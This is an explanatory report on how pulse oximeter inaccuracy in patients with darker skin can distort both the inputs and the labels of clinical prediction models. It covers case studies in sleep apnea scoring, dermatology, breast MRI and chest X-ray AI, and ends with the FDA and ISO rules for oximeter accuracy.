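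## When one instrument shapes both the inputs and the labels

An oximeter's misreading can mislead the doctors who check a label, and it can also enter the label itself. This happens when a program calculates the label from the reading, or when a doctor acts on the reading and the label records what the doctor did. The device engineers and the records staff can then both be right, because they are describing the same error.

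### Sleep apnea scores

People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing, or breathe too shallowly, while asleep. Doctors grade its severity by the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI), the number of such events per hour. An apnea is an almost complete stop in airflow for at least ten seconds. A hypopnea is a partial reduction of at least 30% that also meets a second criterion. *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025) describes the two American rules for this criterion. Under the 3% rule, the sleeper's oxygen saturation must drop by 3 points, or the brain waves must show a brief arousal. Under the 4% rule, saturation must drop by 4 points, with or without an arousal. Medicare and many other insurers accept only the 4% rule.

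A pulse oximeter measures the drop. A constant offset doesn't change the result, because the oximeter reads equally high before and during the event, and the subtraction removes the error. But if the overestimate grows as oxygen falls, as the theory of LEDs and melanin predicts, the measured drop is too small. Suppose 50 of a sleeper's events have a true drop of at least 4 points, and in 10 of those the drop is between 4.0 and 4.4. An oximeter that shows only nine-tenths of every drop would put those 10 below the 4-point limit and so miss a fifth of the events, although its error in each of the 10 is less than half a point.

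In November 2026 Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham reported a difference of about this size (summarised in Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). They used sleep recordings from two American cohorts, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study (SHHS). They identified breathing events by airflow and calculated the proportion that met the 4% oxygen criterion. That proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in MESA, and 20% lower in SHHS. When they scored severity by the heart's response to the events, they found no comparable difference.

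Losing a fifth of hypopneas could change a diagnosis. An AHI of 15 is the usual border between mild and moderate apnea, so someone with 18 hypopneas an hour and no apneas would fall to 14.4 and be classed as mild. The effect should be smaller for most people, because their AHI also includes apneas, which are counted whatever the oximeter shows.

### What the heart rate adds

A breathing event lowers oxygen and speeds up the heart as the nervous system reacts. If Black participants' events were simply milder, both responses should have been weaker. Only the oxygen response was weaker, so the difference probably arises somewhere between the event and the recorded saturation. It could come from the lungs, the blood or the oximeter.

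Haemoglobin that is almost full of oxygen loses little saturation at first, so people who start from a higher true level have smaller drops. In an earlier analysis of 1,955 MESA participants by Azarbarzin's team, Black and White participants had a similar AHI (19.4 and 18.7), but the waking oximeter reading was 96.1% in Black participants and 95.7% in White participants, according to MD Newsline. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* reports a larger difference among sleep-clinic patients, 1.6 points after adjustment. The higher readings might be genuine, which would support a physiological explanation, or they might be oximeter error. More oximeter data of the same kind can't settle which explanation is right. Azarbarzin acknowledged the problem in American Thoracic Society's *The Severity of Sleep Apnea May Be Underestimated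 in Black Patients* (2023), noting that something other than the oximeter could explain the smaller drops.

The events themselves may also differ. *Racial differences in upper airway collapsibility and loop gain* compared young Black and White men with a similar AHI. The Black men had more apneas and fewer but longer hypopneas. Longer and more complete interruptions should produce deeper drops in oxygen. If older people show the same pattern, the shallow recorded drops are harder to explain without attributing them to the oximeter.

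Heart rate is strong evidence only if the heart responds to a given event in the same way in both groups. If Black participants had milder events but a stronger heart response to each one, the heart-rate scores would match between the groups even though the oxygen scores were correct.

Whether the second signal comes from a separate device matters less than whether it shares the error being checked. In a related trial described by Respiratory Therapy, the pulse rate came from a pulse oximeter. An oximeter gets the pulse rate from the timing of the dips in light and the saturation from their relative depth in two colours. Melanin can distort the depths without shifting the timing, so a pulse rate from the same clip is a good check on pigment error. It is a poor check on movement error because a loose probe would spoil both the timing and the depths.

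Azarbarzin and colleagues also looked at outcomes measured without an oximeter. Heart-rate-based severity was associated with cardiovascular events or death in Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based measures had no significant association. This fits an oximeter fault, but the evidence is weak because it rests only on one result being significant and the other not.

The heart-rate measure may also be the better predictor in everyone. Azarbarzin, Sands and colleagues (2021) had already studied it in MESA in *The Sleep Apnea-Specific Pulse-Rate Response Predicts Cardiovascular Morbidity and Mortality*, so that cohort does not provide a new test. It would be more telling if an oxygen-based score predicted heart disease clearly worse in Black participants than in White participants and the heart-rate score showed no such difference.

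Subramanian and colleagues found no racial effect of the 4% rule in 1,354 patients at a Boston hospital. If the oximeter were missing oxygen drops in Black patients, a larger share of Black patients than White patients should pass the 3% rule, which accepts an arousal in place of an oxygen drop, and then fail the 4% rule. The shares were 10.3% of Black patients and 11.9% of White patients. Switching from the 3% rule to the 4% rule lowered the average AHI by about five events an hour in both groups.

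This is counter-evidence, though the comparison could easily miss a loss of events. Both rules use the same oximeter, and the threshold for diagnosis was low, at more than five events an hour. A patient with 20 events an hour would still be diagnosed if the oximeter missed a fifth of them, because 16 would remain. Black patients in the sample had more severe apnea on average, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this may have put them over the threshold despite the oximeter. Both studies could therefore be right, with the error affecting severity grades more than diagnosis. Recording sleepers with an LED oximeter on one hand and a laser oximeter on the other would test the device more directly.

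### A model trained on sleep scores

AI developers use these scores as labels. In *Deep learning for obstructive sleep apnea diagnosis based on single channel oximetry*, Levy, Álvarez and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network called OxiNet to estimate the AHI from a night of oximeter readings and a few clinical details. Its training data came from SHHS, one of the two cohorts in the 2026 study. Technicians had marked the events by airflow, and software had then linked each one to the oxygen and brain-wave signals. The labels followed the 3% rule.

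If such a label depended on the oximeter alone, a model could match it equally well in every group, even if the device was less accurate for some of them. But OxiNet's F1 score for sorting people into four grades of severity was lower for Black participants than for White participants, at 0.66 versus 0.80 in the Cleveland Family Study and 0.71 versus 0.78 in MESA.

Part of the reason may be that the label uses information the model never receives. Scorers identify apneas from airflow and count some hypopneas because of an arousal, so an event with a muted oxygen drop can count in the label while barely showing in the input. Levy and colleagues mention that oximeters are inaccurate in Black patients and that minority groups are scarce in the training data, but the F1 scores can't show how much each contributes. The direction of the errors would help distinguish them, since muted drops should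 make OxiNet underestimate severity. OxiNet made the opposite error when it graded two people without apnea as moderate, both of them Black, but two people are too few to mean much.

Switching to the 4% rule would make the labels worse, but it might also narrow the gap in F1. Arousals would no longer count, so the labels would follow the oximeter more closely, and the model would agree with them better.

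### Labels that record what doctors did

The hospital's warning model learns from transfers to intensive care. No program calculates these labels from oximeter readings, but doctors see the readings before deciding whether to transfer a patient. In *Clinician behavior when skin tone affects test results*, Alsan, Einav and colleagues (2026) studied 3.5 million visits to Veterans Health Administration emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. Black patients received less follow-up care than White patients with the same reading. This gap included supplemental oxygen, according to Stanford University's *Pulse oximeter bias linked to gaps in care for Black patients*. Staff in these departments routinely put an oximeter on every patient at intake, so the comparison did not depend on who later had an arterial blood test.

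The finding implies a cause beyond the faulty device. Suppose that at a reading of 92%, 30% of White patients and 50% of Black patients need extra oxygen, because the reading is too high for more of the Black patients. Doctors who went by the reading alone would treat 30% of each group, so the oximeter's error would leave 20 in every 100 Black patients without oxygen they needed. If doctors actually treat 25% of the Black patients, another 5 go without, and the reading can't explain those 5 because it is the same for both groups.

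Doctors may respond differently to Black patients, or the groups may differ in why they came to hospital. Regression to the mean could also contribute, because Black patients' later readings drift back towards a higher average on a device that reads high for them. Alsan and colleagues rightly include "potentially" when they describe the device's bias as "propagated and potentially amplified" in later care.

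*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* suggests how large the effect could be. In a northern Californian health system, oximeters overestimated blood oxygen by 1 point more in Black patients than in White patients. Among people who came to an emergency department with Covid-19, this was associated with an estimated drop of 3.1 percentage points in the probability of admission and 4.5 points in the probability of receiving oxygen. These estimates don't conflict with the earlier finding on ventilation, because that decision depends less on the oximeter.

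If a model is trained to predict admission or oxygen treatment, patients who needed care but didn't get it are labeled as not needing it. Missed care lowers the number of recorded treatments but can raise the number of deaths, because untreated patients do worse. Suppose that with accurate readings, 20 patients in a group would go to intensive care and 2 would die on the ward. With readings that are too high, 15 go to intensive care and 5 die on the ward. A label that counts "transfer or death" falls from 22 to 20, so the group looks slightly healthier even though three more patients died on the ward.

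The same reassuring reading can discourage a doctor from ordering an arterial sample. The patients with the most misleading readings may then be missing from the data an auditor would use to check the oximeter.

### An audit that finds no gap

Suppose the hospital also trains a model to predict low oxygen. The hospital labels a patient positive if a later oximeter reading is below 90%. In each group of 1,000 patients, 100 have true oxygen levels below 90%. The oximeter is right in group $a$, but in group $b$ it reads too high for 40 of those 100, both when the model makes its prediction and when staff record the outcome. The model flags 80% of the patients with a positive label and nobody else. A quarter of the patients with truly low oxygen die, as do 1% of the others.

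| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen truly low | 100 | 100 |
| Positive label | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 48 |
| Recall against the label | 80% | 80% |
| Recall against true oxygen | 80% | 48% |
| All deaths | 34 | 34 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 20 (59%) | 12 (35%) |

An auditor who has only the readings and labels finds equal recall and no false alarms in either group. Group $b$ has fewer positive labels, but that looks like better health. The statistical tests of the recorded data don't help much either. In the extreme case, where software calculates the label from the same readings that the model receives, $L = g(X)$ for some fixed rule $g$. Then

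$$L \perp A \mid X$$

holds automatically, because once the readings are known there is nothing left for group membership to predict.

Replacing only the oximeter readings could even mislead the auditor. If the auditor gives the model arterial values but keeps the old labels, the model may correctly flag some of the 40 hidden patients, and the auditor will count them as false alarms. The auditor has to change both the input and the label.

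The auditor can detect the problem by checking who died and whom the model had flagged, without knowing whose oxygen was truly low. The model flagged 59% of those who died in group $a$ and 35% of those who died in group $b$. Group $b$ also had as many deaths as group $a$, even though its oxygen appeared better.

For an outcome $W$ to be a clean check, two conditions should hold:

$$W \perp A \mid Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad W \perp X \mid Z, A.$$

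Among patients with the same true oxygen, neither the group nor the oximeter reading should affect the outcome. Death only partly meets these conditions. Doctors treat patients partly according to the reading, so a misleading one can itself raise the risk of death. People also die for reasons unrelated to oxygen. If the oximeter worked perfectly but group $b$ had 20 extra deaths from other causes, the model would have flagged 20 of 54, or 37%, almost the same as with the faulty oximeter. Arterial samples from randomly chosen patients would be a better check because they measure oxygen itself.

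A second oximeter is a more convenient check, but it catches only the errors that the two devices don't share. The SAVE-O2 AI trial (Critical Care Reviews, 2026) tested a machine that adjusts a patient's oxygen supply to keep the reading on its own oximeter between 92% and 94%. All 300 patients also wore an ordinary hospital oximeter. Compared with manual adjustment by staff, the machine increased the share of time that saturation stayed between 90% and 96% by 28 percentage points when measured by its own oximeter, but by only 14 when measured by the hospital's.

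The machine keeps its own oximeter reading in the target range, even when that reading is wrong. If the oximeter reads 4 points high, the machine will hold the patient's true saturation at about 89% and record a success. The hospital oximeter can reveal an error specific to the machine's sensor, but if melanin pushes both readings up, they will agree and both be wrong. The benefit was similar across categories of skin tone, which suggests that the machine controlled the reading similarly well in each. The trial's oximeters could not show whether patients with dark skin had the same blood oxygen levels as patients with lighter skin.

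## Testing whether training caused the gap

The hospital's model could work badly for the smaller group even if the oximeters were accurate and the doctors' transfer decisions were sound. The data scientists blame training, which is the easiest of the three explanations to test. They can retrain the model under different conditions and see whether the gap changes, without blood samples or chart reviews.

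### How training can add a disparity

A model trained on too few examples is unreliable. If only 40 patients in group $b$ deteriorated, training on a different 40 would have led to different predictions for that group.

A model can also have the wrong form for a group. Suppose risk rises steadily with heart rate in group $a$, while in group $b$ a very slow heart is as dangerous as a very fast one. A model that can only fit a straight line will underestimate the risk for patients in group $b$ with very slow hearts, however many patients it is trained on.

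Training usually minimises the total error, so the larger group counts for more. Suppose there are 900 patients in group $a$ and 100 in group $b$. One version of the model is wrong for 10% of group $a$ and 40% of group $b$, and another is wrong for 14% and 20%. The first makes 130 errors and the second makes 146, so training selects the first, even though the gap between groups is 30 percentage points in the first and 6 in the second.

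Models also pick up cues that correlate with the outcome in the training data but have no medical connection to it. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* mentions Covid-19 models that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Such a cue can work well on test images from the same hospitals but fail for a group of patients who mostly go to other hospitals.

### Noise, variance and model bias

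*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into outcome noise, model bias and variance. Outcome noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available inputs would make. The other two are defined by what would happen if the same type of model were trained many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Model bias is the extra error that arises because the typical trained model differs from the best possible prediction, and variance is the extra error that arises because the trained models differ from one another.

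For example, suppose 30% of patients with the same inputs deteriorate. The best prediction for them is 0.3, and its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the outcome noise. If the trained models predict 0.2 on average, model bias adds 0.1², or 0.01. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, variance adds another 0.01, for a total of 0.23.

With $N$, $B$ and $V$ for the averages of the three parts within a group, the gap in error is

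$$E_b-E_a=(N_b-N_a)+(B_b-B_a)+(V_b-V_a).$$

For yes-or-no decisions, the split has the same form, but its terms have weights that can be negative, because a chance difference between models sometimes turns a wrong decision into a right one.

| Part that is larger in one group | Typical reason | Remedy | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | too few examples for so flexible a model | more patients | retrain on resampled data |
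| Model bias | a model too simple to fit both groups | a more flexible model | compare two models on the same data |
| Outcome noise | inputs that reveal less about the outcome | additional measurements | rough bounds only |

Comparing two models is a way to test for model bias because the outcome noise is the same for both and cancels out. Outcome noise is hard to measure when there are many inputs.

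Chen and colleagues also prove that if outcome noise differs between groups, a model without new information can be expected to close the gap only by adding bias or variance. Suppose the best possible model is wrong for 10% of group $a$ and 14% of group $b$. With the same inputs, a developer can equalize the error rates only by making the model wrong for another 4% of group $a$.

### Reading a learning curve

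A learning curve shows how error falls as the training sample grows. Chen and colleagues assume that for each group it approaches the form

$$E_a(n_a)=\alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training examples from group $a$, and $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_a$ describe how fast the avoidable part shrinks. The floor $\delta_a$ is what would remain with unlimited data. It contains the outcome noise and any model bias that more data can't remove. To draw the curve, the data scientists train on random subsets of increasing size, test each model on patients it has not seen, and average over many repetitions.

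Suppose the fitted curves are $0.10+n^{-0.5}$ for group $a$ and $0.14+3n^{-0.5}$ for group $b$.

| Training patients from each group | Error, group $a$ | Error, group $b$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 29% | 14 points |
| 2,500 | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 17% | 6 points |
| Unlimited | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

A hospital with 400 patients from each group could attribute 10 points of its 14-point gap to a shortage of data. Equal representation does not prevent the gap here. Group $b$ needs more examples than group $a$ to reach the same accuracy.

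Chen and colleagues used 32,561 American census records to predict whether people earned more than \$50,000 a year. Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and they did not give it each person's gender. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, a gap of 6 points. Among people below the threshold, it wrongly classed 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women as high earners, a gap of nearly 8 points. When the researchers enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in missed high earners shrank by 40%. From their curves, they estimated that with unlimited data the gap would be about 4 points for missed high earners and 8 points for people wrongly classed as high earners.

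More records of the same kind would therefore do little about the false positives. They might narrow the other gap by a third, but this estimate is rough because the error rate for women had a margin of error of more than 6 points. Extrapolating to an unlimited sample is also risky when most of the error at the sizes tested is still avoidable.

Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with large gaps to find out what else could help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories might help.

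Their hospital experiment, like the eCARTv5 results, shows that group size is an unreliable guide to a model's error. A model predicted death from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, 70.8% of them White and 3.4% Hispanic. Of the five ethnic groups, Hispanic patients were the one for which the model had the lowest error. Its error for Black patients was very different, although they died at a similar rate (10.9%, compared with 10.3% for Hispanic patients).

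### Why the floor does not identify the cause

Random errors in the oximeter and in the labels both add to outcome noise. In the invented curves, the floor is 10% in group $a$ and 14% in group $b$. That difference could arise because clerks recorded the wrong outcome for a random 5% of group $b$, because oximeter readings scatter more in group $b$, or because the patients' illnesses really do differ in how predictable they are. The learning curves would look the same in all three cases, so they can show that more data won't close the gap, but not whether to check the oximeters or the charts.

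Consistent errors are harder to detect. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. If every doctor applies a stricter standard to group $b$, a model that knows the group can learn that standard, so none of the three parts need grow. If the oximeter reads exactly 3 points high in group $b$ and the model cannot tell the groups apart, the resulting error counts as model bias, because the definition compares the model with the best possible prediction, which uses the group. The data scientists would then blame the model for a fault in the oximeter. They can check by adding group membership to the inputs. If the gap closes, possible reasons include a group-specific error in the readings and a real difference in risk.

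### Age and breast tumours

Researchers have tested several of these explanations on MAMA-MIA, a dataset of breast MRI scans from 1,506 women with cancer. Software that outlines the tumours does worse on younger patients. The usual explanation is that younger women have denser breast tissue, which hides a tumour's edges. But radiologists may also find those edges harder to draw, so the labels could be worse too.

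Parikh, Das and Feragen, in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), trained the same type of neural network under five conditions, each time using 349 patients from each of three age groups (up to 40, 40 to 55, and 55 or over). Each tumour in the dataset has two outlines, one by expert radiologists and one by an existing program. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. All scores below use the experts' outlines as the reference.

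| Training outlines | Youngest group | Oldest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Automated for the young, where these were good | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Automated for the old, where these were good | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Experts', with equal shares of hard cases in each group | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Automated for everyone | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The gap persisted with equal numbers, so scarcity alone does not explain it. Balancing easy and hard cases barely changed it either. However, the researchers graded difficulty partly by how well the existing program had done, and two tumours graded equally hard can be hard for different reasons.

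The partial swaps were meant to test whether the gap depended on label quality, and the researchers conclude that the swaps had no meaningful effect. The test is weak because they replaced an expert outline only where both reviewers rated the automated one "good" and it closely matched the expert's, so the labels changed very little. One swap raised the gap to 0.057 because the model improved on older patients, but each gap has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the rise could be chance.

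Training on the automated outlines for everyone had a clearer effect. Those outlines were less accurate for younger patients, and the resulting model's gap was about two-thirds larger than that of the model trained on the experts' outlines. Faulty labels can therefore enlarge this disparity, and they also distort its measurement. When the researchers scored the model trained on expert outlines against the automated ones, its measured gap rose from 0.040 to 0.056.

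That leaves the gap of 0.040 to explain. Tumours in the youngest group were on average 66% larger than in the oldest, and their sizes varied more. Parikh and colleagues conclude that young patients' tumours are intrinsically harder for a model to learn. Size alone does not explain the gap well, however. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026) tested outlining software from 20 teams at three hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and small tumours were the hardest to outline. If only size mattered, younger women should have had the better scores. Blurred edges or irregular growth could matter more.

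The challenge found no systematic difference by age or breast density. The gap might therefore depend on the hospital, but the leading teams still had average gaps of 0.04 to 0.06 between their best and worst subgroups, so an age gap of 0.04 could easily go unnoticed. A companion analysis, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025), found that the age effect persisted after adjusting for each scan's original collection. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in the automated outlines' scores.

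The experts' outlines might also be less accurate for young women. Neither analysis can rule this out, because both use those outlines as the correct answer. To test this, several radiologists could outline the same tumours independently. Larger disagreements in young patients would suggest that the gap comes from the labels or from blurred images.

### Skin tone in dermatology

In dermatology, a biopsy gives a much better label than a doctor's judgement of a photograph. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, collected 656 photographs of skin lesions that had been biopsied at Stanford clinics. As far as they could, they matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin by diagnosis, age, sex and the date of the photograph. They tested how well three existing algorithms could tell cancers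 from benign lesions. They could retrain only two, because they had no access to the inner workings of the third.

| Algorithm | AUC before, light skin | AUC before, dark skin | AUC after retraining, light skin | AUC after retraining, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm had done no better than guessing on dark skin. After further training on the diverse photographs, both algorithms did about equally well on light and dark skin. The photographs of dark skin must contain enough information for a model to reach that accuracy, so the camera is an unlikely explanation for the original gap. The camera could still prevent accuracy from rising further. Weir and colleagues note that a camera's white balance and exposure affect how it records skin colour.

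The improvement is weaker evidence about whether the labels or the sample caused the gap, because the new images differed from the old ones in several ways. They included more dark skin, but they also had biopsy-confirmed labels, included uncommon diseases, and were ordinary clinical photographs rather than the magnified images used to train HAM10000. DeepDerm also gained 0.11 on light skin, so something other than the added dark skin must have helped it.

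HAM10000 provides better evidence that the gap came from a scarcity of dark skin in the training data. The model's gain was almost entirely on dark skin, and its original training data came from predominantly white patients. Biopsies had confirmed every cancer in that data, so mislabelled cancers are unlikely to have caused the model's gap. Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm on its original data with methods designed to make models fairer, and the gap remained, as would be expected if the data contained too little dark skin to learn from.

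Labels could still matter for other algorithms. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge the photographs and took the majority view. The dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Among common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. Each skin-tone group had fewer than 50 cancers, so these figures are imprecise, particularly the 13-point difference. But training a model on such judgements would probably teach it to miss cancers more often on dark skin, and adding photographs with the same kind of label would not fix this.

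An experiment could separate the two causes by retraining four copies of an algorithm. Two copies would train on the same extra images of light skin, one with biopsy labels and the other with dermatologists' labels. The other two would train on an equal number of images of dark skin, labeled in the same two ways. If the choice of images affected the gap but the choice of labels did not, the sample would be the likelier cause.

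Later work suggests that skin tone is not the main reason these models fail in new clinics. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on skin cancers and other growths, then tested it on photographs of mostly non-cancerous conditions such as eczema and infections. The model's image features were kept fixed, and only a simple classifier was trained on top. Average recall across disease categories was 62% on familiar diseases and 21% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. On the Stanford photographs, the gap between skin tones was 10 to 18 points across four models, but its direction varied. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose model did worst on the darkest.

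These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A model can fail in a new clinic mainly because it wasn't trained on eczema, and also be worse at recognising the same cancer on dark skin. The skin-tone comparison also used only 55 to 77 test images per group, and chance alone would almost always produce some difference between the best and worst of three groups, even if the model were equally accurate on all of them. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, finds that accuracy tends to be higher on lighter skin.

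### X-ray machines and race

With chest X-rays, it can be unclear whether a fault involving the machine's settings belongs to the instrument or the model. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) reported that models wrongly called patients healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, younger or insured through Medicaid. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) showed that models could identify a patient's race from an X-ray, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 among people of similar body mass index. This led to concern that diagnostic models use race as a shortcut.

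In a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*, Lotter traced part of this ability to how staff take the X-ray. The beam can enter from the back, usually with the patient standing, or from the front, as it often does with a portable machine at the bedside. The heart looks larger in the second view because it is further from the detector. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes the view as a major contributor to models' ability to recognise race. Lotter also reduced the racial difference in missed diagnoses by using a separate decision threshold for each view.

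In an invented example, a model with one threshold detects 90% of disease in pictures of standing patients and 70% in bedside pictures. If 20% of group $a$'s diseased patients and 60% of group $b$'s have bedside pictures, recall is 86% in group $a$ and 78% in group $b$. Lowering the threshold for bedside pictures until recall there is also 90% removes the gap but causes more false alarms.

Neither machine in the example makes errors because of a patient's group. The hospital knows which view it used, so a model could take the view into account and correct for it. The gap is therefore best described as a model fault that a difference between instruments exposed. That conclusion would change if bedside pictures were too blurred to show the disease. Changing the threshold would then only trade missed cases for false alarms, and the hospital would need better pictures. Comparing the AUC in the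 two views helps to tell these situations apart, because changing the threshold cannot alter the AUC. But the comparison needs patients with similar illnesses, since bedside patients are usually sicker.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two American hospitals, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups. The false alarm rate did differ in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 points. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant gap in false alarms, so the view does not fully explain the gap.

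Balancing the pretraining data by race did not narrow the gap. Each model had an encoder, which turned an image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier, which turned those numbers into a diagnosis. Encoders pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category led to a median gap in false alarms of 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for encoders pretrained on the hospital's usual mix. Even an untrained encoder with random settings led to a gap of 9.3 points. This is good evidence that racial imbalance in pretraining did not cause the gap. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers' training data, because the researchers still trained the classifiers on the usual mix.

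The models may have ranked patients better in some groups than in others, even though no difference in AUC was significant. At the hospital with the larger false-alarm gaps, the median difference in AUC was 0.06, and a difference typically had to be about 0.08 for the test to detect it. Even the best possible model can produce a gap at a shared threshold if illness is more common in one group.

A model's ability to recognise race also doesn't prove that it uses race to make a diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs and tested models at a second hospital. The AUC for recognising race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic AUC barely changed (0.742 to 0.738). The average racial difference in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 there, but rose slightly at the original hospital. If race had been an important shortcut, making it harder to recognise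 should have narrowed the gap more consistently, although cropping removed only a little of the information about race.

### When retraining hides another fault

Retraining can close a gap that training didn't cause. In the earlier example, the oximeter reads 3 points high in group $b$ only. The first model doesn't use group membership as an input and misses many patients in group $b$. The data scientists add 5,000 patients from that group, include group membership as an input and retrain. The new model learns to raise the alarm below 93 instead of 90 in that group, and the gap disappears.

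More data helped only because the model needed it to learn the oximeter's error. Researchers might conclude from the improvement that the sample had been too small, but nurses will still see readings that are 3 points too high.

Giving the retrained model accurate blood values would expose the mistake. If training had been the only problem, the model should do at least as well as before. Instead, it will raise false alarms for patients in group $b$ whose true saturation is between 90 and 93, because it still corrects for an error that is no longer there. The same would happen on the wards if the hospital bought better oximeters and kept the model.

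Wrong labels can also make retraining look successful. If doctors transfer too few patients from group $b$, a larger sample will help the model predict those transfers more accurately. Recall against the recorded label rises, but patients whom doctors should have transferred but didn't still count as healthy. The data scientists need test cases with reviewed charts to see whether the new model finds more of the patients who were really in danger.

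If retraining on extra patients doesn't close the gap, training may still be the cause. The extra patients may be too few to matter, or the model may be too simple to learn from them. The data scientists should therefore use separate runs to vary the number of patients, the flexibility of the model and the weight given to each group. They should score every version on the same test cases, using blood values and reviewed labels wherever the hospital has them.

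## Matching the repair to the diagnosis

The hospital's three teams proposed buying oximeters, redefining the outcome and retraining the model. Each repair deals with one cause, and each needs different people to carry it out. For example, a hospital can order a chart review next week, but it can't change the light source in an oximeter.

| Diagnosis | Deciding test | Repair | Responsible party |
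|---|---|---|---|
| Oximeter reads higher or scatters more in one group | Arterial samples taken at the same moment as readings | Better device, with confirmatory blood tests until it arrives | Manufacturer and hospital buyers |
| Label misses more true cases in one group | Chart review by doctors who don't know the group | New target, or newly collected labels | Hospital and model developer |
| Too few patients from one group | Learning curve for each group | More patients | Model developer, with hospitals that hold the data |
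| Model fits one group badly despite enough data | Retraining with group membership, a more flexible model or new weights | A group-aware model or a different objective | Model developer |
| The same misreading affects inputs and labels | Replacing both with independent measurements | New device and new label together | All of the above |

To find out whether a repair has worked, the hospital should repeat the test that identified the source of the disparity. A better score on the old records isn't enough, because those records may contain the fault.

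### Better oximeters and the rules for them

Manufacturers can make oximeters less sensitive to pigment in several ways. FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024) lists lasers or other narrow-band light, sensors without highly reflective or coloured bandages, and devices that show a number only when the pulse signal is strong. The drawback of the last option is that patients with poor circulation would lose some of their readings, so a warning model would have missing values in place of wrong ones.

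In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter tests in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

| | Guidance of 2013 | Draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | at least 10 | at least 150 |
| Pairs of readings and blood values | at least 200 | at least 3,000 |
| Skin tones | two dark-skinned people or 15%, whichever is more | at least 25% in each of three groups on the Monk scale |
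| ARMS | below 3 points | below 3 points, including the margin of error |
| Difference in offset between skin tones | no limit | below 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and below 3.5 points at 70% to 85% |

The draft applies the limits on offset both to the three Monk groups and to a 100° difference in typology angle at the sensor. The maker must also show that each difference plus its margin of error is below its limit, which is one reason for the large sample. In the earlier example, a comparison of six dark-skinned with six light-skinned people had a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so a device would fail the 1.5-point limit even if the study found no difference. With 50 people in each group, the margin is about 0.6, and a device passes if the measured difference is below 0.9. This may help explain why only one of the 34 oximeters in the laboratory comparison passed the anticipated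 FDA rule with 24 volunteers.

The draft was not final in October 2026, although comments had closed on 10 March 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the oximeter document on a third list of guidances "under construction", outside its two priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. The agency publishes second-tier documents as resources permit. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* gives a general goal of settling 80% of drafts within three years of the end of comments, which for this draft would be March 2028. The 2013 guidance stands until the draft is final, though neither version is legally binding.

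ISO has moved faster on the international standard, publishing a new edition of *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) on 10 April 2026. The table of contents published by DIN, the German standards institute, lists an annex on accuracy, sample size and "pigmentation differential bias". According to Pologe and colleagues, a 2025 draft required at least 24 volunteers, with six from the darkest Monk categories and six from the lightest.

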